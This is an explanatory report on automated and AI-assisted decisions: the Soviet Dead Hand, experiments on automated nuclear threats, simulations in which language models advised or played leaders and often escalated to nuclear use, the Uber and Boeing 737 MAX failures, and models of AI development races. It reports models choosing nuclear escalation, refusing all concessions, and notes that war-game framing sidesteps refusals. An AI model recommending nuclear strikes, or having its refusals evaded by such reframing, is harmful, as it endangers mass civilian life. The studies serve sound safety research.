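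Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, was designed to deliver a launch order even if the normal chain of command had failed. Its command missiles carried radio transmitters that would send the order to the missile silos, bypassing every level of command in between. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes the likely sequence. Leaders who suspected an attack would first send a preliminary command. This would not launch any missiles, but it would authorise a reserve command post to order a launch if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were out of action. Sensors would check for the light, radiation, ground shocks and air pressure of an explosion.

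Valery Yarynich, an officer who spent his career on Soviet nuclear command systems, visited Perimeter's deep concrete bunkers in the early 1980s. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), a handful of duty officers there might have had to decide whether to retaliate. A Wired account quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* suggests that the person on duty could have been a senior minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.

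Former insiders disagree about whether the system needed these officers. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told Hines that the Dead Hand existed and could launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button. He said it was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, whose team had designed the automatic trigger, told Hines and colleagues that the chief of the General Staff had rejected the design on Korobushin's own advice and that it "was never realized".

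Surikov's version is more convincing because it fits the documents. According to Podvig, Soviet papers show that officials discussed an automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a dangerous period after warning the adversary. The idea had too little support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way. Korobushin may have been describing the design rather than what the military built. Both interviews survive only as summaries written from notes, so the interviewer may also have misunderstood Korobushin. How Perimeter works today, if it still does, is not public.

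The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which Yarynich later called utter stupidity, since such a system deters only an adversary who knows about it. But it may have been useful even while secret. The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge* cites Yarynich as saying that it protected against hasty decisions. Leaders who received a doubtful alarm could activate Perimeter and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if they died. If so, Perimeter reduced the pressure to launch quickly, which is what makes false missile alarms dangerous.

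A false launch would have required leaders to activate the system, the sensors to detect explosions, the link to Moscow to fail and the duty officers to agree. These events are unlikely to coincide by chance, but one cause could produce several of them. An accidental nuclear explosion in Moscow would both set off the sensors and cut the link. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion, presumably taking it for an accident. An automatic system would retaliate unless its programmers had anticipated that case. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, Korobushin replied only that the system was not switched on.

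### Why a state might automate a threat

If two countries can destroy each other, either one's threat to use nuclear weapons is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of reasoning famous in the 1960s. Handing the launch decision to a computer is an extreme version of throwing out the wheel, since the computer would retaliate as programmed even if that were suicidal.

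Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American nuclear strategists, have called for a US dead hand because hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave leaders less time to respond. If an attacker expects retaliation even after killing the president, it has less reason to attack.

Any added deterrence has to outweigh the danger of a false launch. Let a be the yearly chance of a nuclear attack without the system, r the share of attacks it would deter, and s the yearly chance that it triggers falsely. The system lowers the overall chance of nuclear war only if

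a × r > s

Suppose a, the yearly chance of a nuclear attack without the system, is 1 in 500, and the system would deter a quarter of attacks. It would then prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average, so it would reduce the risk of war only if it triggered falsely less often than that. If it triggered falsely once in 200 years, the yearly chance of war would rise from 0.2% to 0.65%. As with missile warning, no one could establish from experience that the system was safe enough, because 95% confidence would require about 6,000 years without a false trigger.

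Switching the system on only in a crisis greatly improves the estimated trade-off, but a crisis is also when ordinary bombing, sabotage or hacking is most likely to cut communications with the capital, which could trigger the system falsely. Suppose a crisis comes once in 50 years and carries a 10% chance of attack. Deterring a quarter of attacks would lower that chance by 2.5 percentage points, so the system would do more good than harm if its chance of triggering falsely during the crisis were below 2.5%.

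An officer in the launch chain who refused to act on nine out of ten false triggers would cut false launches by 90%. However, the same officer might also refuse to fire after a real attack, and a rival who knows this has less reason to fear retaliation. A state that wants its threat to be as believable as possible therefore has a reason to remove the officer.

### Testing automated threats on British MPs

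In *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether people find automated threats more convincing. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European NATO countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch decision. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

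They ran the experiment three times, on 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024 and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Each member of the public read about one kind of threat, while the MPs read about both in random order.

In the first survey, people thought Russia was 12 percentage points more likely to carry out the automated threat than the ordinary one, and that an accidental launch was 13 points more likely. 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line under the automated threat, compared with 11% under the ordinary one. The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Most of the results held, but the drop in willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

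The MPs were about nine points less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. But they did not find the automated threat more believable, and put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39% in both cases. They also did not think an accident was more likely.

This combination is odd because, in theory, automated threats work by being more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been more cautious because they were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or that they thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test either. The result could also be partly due to chance, since it comes from 117 people and was the only significant effect among the three outcomes reported for MPs.

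The scenario also removed the biggest practical obstacle to an automated threat, which is proving that it is real. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. In a real crisis, a government might suspect that Putin had kept a hidden override, making the threat little better than an ordinary one. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), the researchers' article for War on the Rocks, summarises the study as finding automated threats more credible and more effective, but only the first survey clearly showed both.

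Automated threats could make war more likely even if they make opponents back down more often. Suppose NATO has a 50% chance of crossing the line after an ordinary threat and a 41% chance after an automated one. If Putin would carry out the ordinary threat 39% of the time, as the MPs guessed, the chance of a nuclear launch is about 20%. The automated system always fires, so the chance of a launch is the full 41%. NATO's chance of crossing the line would have to fall below 20% for automation to make a launch less likely, and nothing in the surveys suggests so large an effect.

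### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

A language model that only advises does not bind its user in this way, but its advice might still push a leader towards escalation. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a strategy scholar at King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic), GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play national leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

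The two imaginary countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from a ladder of 30 steps. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one was a return to the starting positions. The other 21 ran from diplomatic protest through conventional war and nuclear threats to an all-out attack on the enemy's capital and population. The models received a description of each step but not its number.

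Counting a game against itself as two, each model played 14 times:

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 14 (100%) | 14 (100%) | 13 (93%) |
| Limited nuclear use or above | 12 (86%) | 11 (79%) | 9 (64%) |
| Threat against major cities or above | 9 (64%) | 4 (29%) | 5 (36%) |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 (7%) | 2 (14%) |

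The second row may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because it also counts models that reached any step above limited use, and two of those steps are only threats. A model that went straight to threatening cities is counted even if it never fired.

Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

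GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that its opponents learned to ignore it, and it lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached the level of limited nuclear use in every game and won 75% of them. The games with deadlines also had different stories, which may explain some of the change.

A rule for random accidents caused two of the three all-out attacks. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5, 10 or 15% chance that the game would replace that action with another up to three steps higher. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the model whose action was replaced was told it was an accident. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a campaign of limited nuclear strikes in another, and the rule turned both into all-out war. The paper's main text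 describes these attacks as accidents, but some of its footnotes describe them as GPT-5.2's own choices. Gemini launched the third all-out attack deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game in which its briefing warned of an imminent enemy strike.

The accident rule is artificial, but it captures a real danger of making nuclear threats. If each nuclear-level turn carries a 10% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in ten such turns is 65%. An accident low on the ladder may be recoverable, but one step from the top, any accident means all-out war, so a leader who deliberately stops there still depends on luck to avoid it.

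The game's design also encouraged escalation. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a country with a big enough lead won the game even if it had just fought a nuclear war. One briefing warned that allies would defect if the leader backed down, and another said that the side that struck first would probably survive. These rules partly explain why the models made no concessions, though the absence of even a symbolic one in about 650 choices is still striking.

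### How other studies compare

Earlier studies found similar tendencies in older models. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran war games among invented countries led by language models. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but Lamparth and colleagues write in their summary only that the models "can be". The comparison is still valuable because most other studies have no human players.

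In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international-relations experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country that the model was advising and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

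The models were much less warlike than in Payne's games. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for the Chinese model GLM. Almost all of these answers recommended a threat, not an attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a nuclear attack most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers to an escalation question agreeing only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models were most likely to recommend a nuclear option when advising North Korea. Three models became more likely to recommend one when added sentences described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

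The second August study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), varied the language. It asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. In one version the country was already certain to win, so a strike was pointless.

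In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended one in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs, and every French and Portuguese run. But using Japanese is not a dependable safeguard, because five other models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a strike in most runs whatever the language.

The language in which the model reasoned mattered most. When the researcher told Claude Sonnet to reason in Japanese about an English prompt, it recommended a strike in 37% of runs, compared with 93% when told to reason in English. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on the victims of the atomic bombings, and that reasoning in Japanese brings up these associations. This is plausible but unproven, since nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data. It is just as worrying that merely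 telling the model to reason in English, which it would presumably have done anyway, raised the rate from 40% to 93%.

### What the simulations show about real advice

All three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, and it appeared to behave differently in each. It recommended a strike in at least 93% of runs in Touchent's game, but an actual nuclear attack in less than 2% of its answers in the benchmark. In Payne's games, its choices ranged from extreme caution to nuclear war, though it never chose the highest step. The studies therefore don't show how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis, because the answer depends so heavily on how the question is put.

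The models may also respond differently to a game than they would to a real crisis. Touchent used a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Such refusals could mean that the models would be more cautious in reality. But a military planner might also describe a real decision in the abstract terms of a war game, perhaps without meaning to get around the model's safeguards. Newer models have replaced those in these studies and may behave differently.

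The inconsistency matters because staff can ask a model the same question many times. If a model recommends a nuclear option 10% of the time and its answers are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five answers will recommend one. An official who already favours a strike could keep asking until the model recommends it, then show the president only that answer. Advisers have always been able to select evidence, but a model can produce a well-argued case for either side in seconds.

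A leader would be in a poor position to notice. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argued in a 2020 essay that people cope badly with nuclear decisions. People feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. When they have too much information and too little time, they also tend to fix on one easily defended goal, such as national security, and neglect the rest. The volume and speed of digital information make this worse.

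An AI adviser could help a leader by picking out the few reports that matter from thousands, or by requiring an estimate of the dead. It could also leave out important reports or any mention of the dead. In Touchent's pointless-strike version, Claude Sonnet recommended a strike in 1 of the 13 runs where its English reasoning included moral language, and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. The moral language may not have caused the restraint, but a summary that describes a strike only as the surest way to win gives an overloaded leader no reason to think about its victims. Testing real officials with and without such summaries would show more about this danger than further games between models.

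### Pledges to keep humans in control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear launches, according to War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*. In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their short statement committed the two leading AI powers to the same principle but included no way to check compliance.

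Researchers disagree about whether Russia has made a similar promise. Jensen and colleagues write that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said "in some form" that humans will stay in control: Russia, the United States, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Russia has made no such pledge. They may differ over how explicit a statement has to be. The disagreement matters because Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario involves Russia, which inherited Perimeter.

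These pledges rule out a fully automatic launch, but Perimeter would probably comply because it has duty officers. The pledges also barely cover who or what prepares the information a leader acts on. If a state broke its pledge in order to frighten a rival, other governments would probably find out, because the threat works only if the rival knows about it. They would have much more trouble detecting a system meant only to guarantee retaliation, or a language model that drafts a president's options, and the language model would not break the pledge at all.

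## Products rushed by competition: Uber's self-driving car and the Boeing 737 MAX

Fear of a rival can lead a company to take risks with a product. Investigators have studied two such products in detail. In March 2018, a self-driving test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Uber's car used machine learning. The software involved in the Boeing crashes, called MCAS, followed fixed rules and was not AI, but Boeing had let it move an important flight control without a command from the pilots.

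### The crash in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system was approaching at about 44 mph, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

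| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
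| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds and system plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | Operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from how objects of that kind usually move. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the past positions. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, so it did not detect that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber could have foreseen such crossings, since it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

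Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because the system sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and the company worried that these false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the system checked the hazard or the operator took over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

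By a rough calculation, full braking as soon as the system recognised the emergency would have cut the speed at which the car hit Herzberg from 39 mph to about 14. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and had about 73 feet to go. Police found that it could brake at about 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet, but the calculation allows a fifth of a second for the brakes to work. If Uber had removed only the system's delay before braking, the car would still have been going about 35 mph, because Uber also limited how suddenly the system could brake.

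The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and Volvo had not designed the brakes to handle conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in a good result, but a British testing centre also found that a standard Volvo avoided a dummy or slowed down considerably. When Uber resumed testing that December, it had changed its radar frequency and could leave Volvo's system on.

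### One operator instead of two

Because automatic braking was so limited, Uber was relying on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and gave her inattention as the probable cause.

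Automation bias made the operator's inattention predictable, since she had already completed the route 73 times. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year.

Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second employee, who logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave this task to the driver, along with a simpler tablet, and told the NTSB that the change let it increase the number of test cars. Two employees could now cover twice as many miles, according to Business Insider, but the only person watching the road sometimes had to look away to use the tablet. Some employees had objected on safety grounds, according to Morris's *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (2018).

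Uber weakened two safeguards at once by limiting automatic braking and relying on one employee in the car. Limiting the braking was easier to defend if someone was always watching the road, and having only one employee was easier to defend if the car could stop itself.

### The pressure to catch up with Waymo

Uber had a strong commercial reason to hurry. In 2016 its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said that if a competitor launched a much cheaper or better self-driving service first, "then Uber is no longer a thing", according to Business Insider's *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*. The leading competitor, Waymo, had begun as a Google project in 2009, six years before Uber set up its self-driving unit in 2015.

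Waymo's test cars in California drove nearly 5,600 miles on average before a driver had to take over. Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach 13 miles, according to *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018). The companies may have counted interventions differently, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. Thirteen miles is little more than one lap of the 11-mile Tempe route, so the cars still needed frequent help when Uber removed the second employee from them.

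Uber planned to open a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, but its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the project, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. The unit's leaders wanted to impress Khosrowshahi with a smooth demonstration ride, according to a 2018 Business Insider investigation that interviewed seven current and former employees. In November 2017, a planning document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve.

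The timing is suggestive, but the engineers gave safety as the reason in their email, which is consistent with what Uber told the NTSB about false alarms. Uber's leaders also disputed the investigation's account, according to a later Business Insider article. The evidence that money affected the project's pace is stronger. Some employees received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, and Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives".

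### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's rival, launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus jets, and within weeks Boeing decided instead to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. If a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one false reading could activate it in normal flight. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but if the false reading continued, MCAS would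 push the nose down again about five seconds later.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. In the final design, MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second. At that rate, the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and reach the 2.5-degree limit for a single activation within ten.

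Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX after a short computer course instead of expensive simulator training. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. This gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a minor change. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots did not know it existed.

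The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the results. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off in Indonesia with a faulty replacement sensor, and MCAS began to push the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain's log entry did not mention that they had cut the power. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

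Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots how to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings soon after take-off. The crew cut the power to the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They apparently turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

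Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide within days. It returned to service in the United States only after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading. Pilots now also have to train in a simulator.

### How much competition explains

The House committee identified production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest and Boeing's influence over the FAA as the main factors. It wrote that heavy pressure to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report, which Republicans on the committee called partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, the committee had obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing,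 the FAA and others, and Boeing's commercial motives were not secret.

For some decisions, the companies' own statements or contracts show the commercial reason. For others, the role of competition is an inference:

| Decision | Documented reason | Role of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Uber used one operator per car | To run more test cars | Probable, since Uber was trying to catch up |
| Uber limited emergency braking | To avoid dangerous false alarms | Possible, through pressure for a smoother ride |
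| Boeing put new engines on the 737 | To answer the A320neo | Direct |
| Boeing avoided simulator training | To make the MAX cheaper for airlines to adopt | Direct |
| Boeing let MCAS rely on one sensor | It expected pilots to handle a failure | Uncertain |

Competition is a weak explanation for Boeing's use of a single sensor. The aircraft already had a second one, and comparing the two would have added little to its cost. Boeing may have worried that a more elaborate system would draw regulators' attention and lead to more pilot training, but it may also have underestimated the danger.

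Poor safety culture explains some of Uber's failures better than competition does. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or safety plan, and that its head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in safety. It did not name competition as a cause. The unit was spending at least $600 million a year, so it could easily have afforded a safety manager and someone to watch the recordings. Waymo faced the same competition but did not have the same safety record.

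Weak regulation also mattered. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing self-driving cars. The federal government asked developers for safety reports but did not require them. Only 16 developers had submitted one by late 2019, although 62 had permits to test in California alone. In aviation, the FAA had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing's own employees.

This weakness also came partly from competition. When California stopped Uber's tests in San Francisco in December 2016, Uber moved the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them and criticised California's regulation. States that compete for investment have a reason to scrutinise companies less.

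Competition is therefore a good explanation for both companies' hurry. Whether that hurry killed people depended on managers and regulators, who could have insisted on basic safeguards. Military commanders at Minab, who faced time pressure but no market competition, had cut back similar safeguards.

### Waymo's slower expansion

Waymo got permission to carry passengers on Bay Area freeways in March 2024, but in April it was still using human drivers there, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). Its driverless freeway service in California began only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). This caution may reflect a better safety culture, but Waymo also had a lead of several years and a very rich parent company, so waiting hurt it less than it would have hurt Uber.

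Waymo's safety record is good overall. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. It also reports 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. There is much less evidence on deaths, because human drivers would be expected to have only about three over that distance, at the average US rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

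An average can also hide a specific weakness that every car in the fleet shares. In April 2024, six Waymo cars got stuck after one pulled into a coned-off area and the others followed. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars after some passed stopped school buses. In May 2026, it paused freeway rides because its cars were entering construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

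Waymo resumed freeway rides in July and expanded its service area in August. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. The company had returned to freeways before solving the problem, but there is no public evidence that competition was the reason.

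Delaying self-driving cars can also lead to deaths. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars have about 18 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 100, so keeping them off the road means more injuries. But this is a reason to hurry only once a car is safer than the drivers it replaces, and nobody had shown that Uber's car was safer.

### Why the deaths stopped at hundreds

Uber had only 40 test cars in Tempe, and airlines were flying fewer than 400 MAX aircraft when regulators grounded them. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing about 2,900 people. Those deaths would have been spread over decades, giving regulators many chances to act.

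A much larger fleet of self-driving cars could kill people faster. Suppose a company sent a faulty update to 10 million cars overnight, and 1 in 1,000 crashed the next morning, each killing one person. The crashes would kill 10,000 people, possibly before anyone had traced the cause. The company could prevent this by updating a few thousand cars first and waiting a week, but a company trying to beat a rival may be tempted to skip the wait.

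### When competition rewards safety

A company that cares only about profit will delay a product to make it safer if

r × L > D

Here r is how much the delay reduces the chance of a serious accident, L is what an accident would cost the company, and D is what the delay would cost. If a three-month delay lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points and an accident would cost $5 billion, the delay is worth $100 million to the company. The company will wait if the delay costs $60 million, but it will go ahead if a rival is about to take its customers and the delay would cost $150 million.

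Competition can also raise L, because customers who lose trust in one company can switch to another. The MAX crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars (Levin, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, 2020), and some airlines cancelled their orders. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, the year after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

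These losses were probably much larger than the cost of adding a second operator or comparing two sensors. If managers had estimated the risks correctly, self-interest alone might have made them act. But buyers could not see the risks either, since airlines did not know how MCAS worked and passengers knew even less. Boeing could therefore gain sales by offering a cheaper training course without losing any for relying on one sensor. Managers may also collect a bonus for meeting a deadline and leave before an accident happens.

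The incentive is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $20 billion could cut the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. That would be worth $2 billion to society but at most $20 million to the company. Competition for customers can't close this gap, because a bankrupt company has no more customers to lose.

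Regulators can make a company pay for a risk before it causes a disaster. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, said freeways matter to Waymo because airport trips are "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock" (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026). California's ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed its cars' problem with construction zones, so the company now loses money every week that the problem remains.

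## The race between AI developers

If one AI developer caused a catastrophe, its rivals would probably suffer too, whereas Uber's crash in Tempe did not hurt Waymo's passengers. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this kind of race and reached different conclusions about whether a shared danger makes competitors slow down. Since 2023, AI companies have taken steps both to slow down and to speed up.

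Most of these models describe a race to build AI that surpasses people at everything. The same reasoning applies to narrower systems if caution takes time and a disaster would hurt every competitor. Suppose two companies are each about to release an AI system that is expert at finding software flaws. If one company spends an extra month testing its safeguards, the other may take its customers. But if criminals used either system to shut down a country's hospitals, governments might ban both.

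### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) sets out the best-known model of a race between AI developers. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

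A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 is equally happy whoever wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win and succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, the result is worth (1 − e) × s to it. It therefore overtakes if

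s − Δ > (1 − e) × s

which simplifies to s > Δ ÷ e. To stay ahead, the leader can be only as careful as

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader has a lead of 0.3 and enmity is 1, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of a disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, its safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of a disaster falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can maintain complete safety.

The leader in this model fully understands the danger, but it accepts a 70% chance of disaster because more caution would make disaster more likely. If it raised its safety to 0.5, the second team would win with a safety just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be about 80%.

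### More teams and more information

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they shrink the leader's lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is a third when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five. Armstrong and colleagues also compared teams that know everyone's capability with teams that know only their own, or not even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

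| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about how capable they or their rivals are, because each team can then consider only the average benefit of cutting corners. Let s be the chance that the winning team avoids disaster, and e be how much a team prefers its own safe win to a rival's. With n teams, cutting safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x, for an expected gain of x × s × e. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1 in n cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of x ÷ n. The gain and loss are equal when s = 1 ÷ (e × n). A team that knows a rival is close behind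 has a much stronger reason to cut safety.

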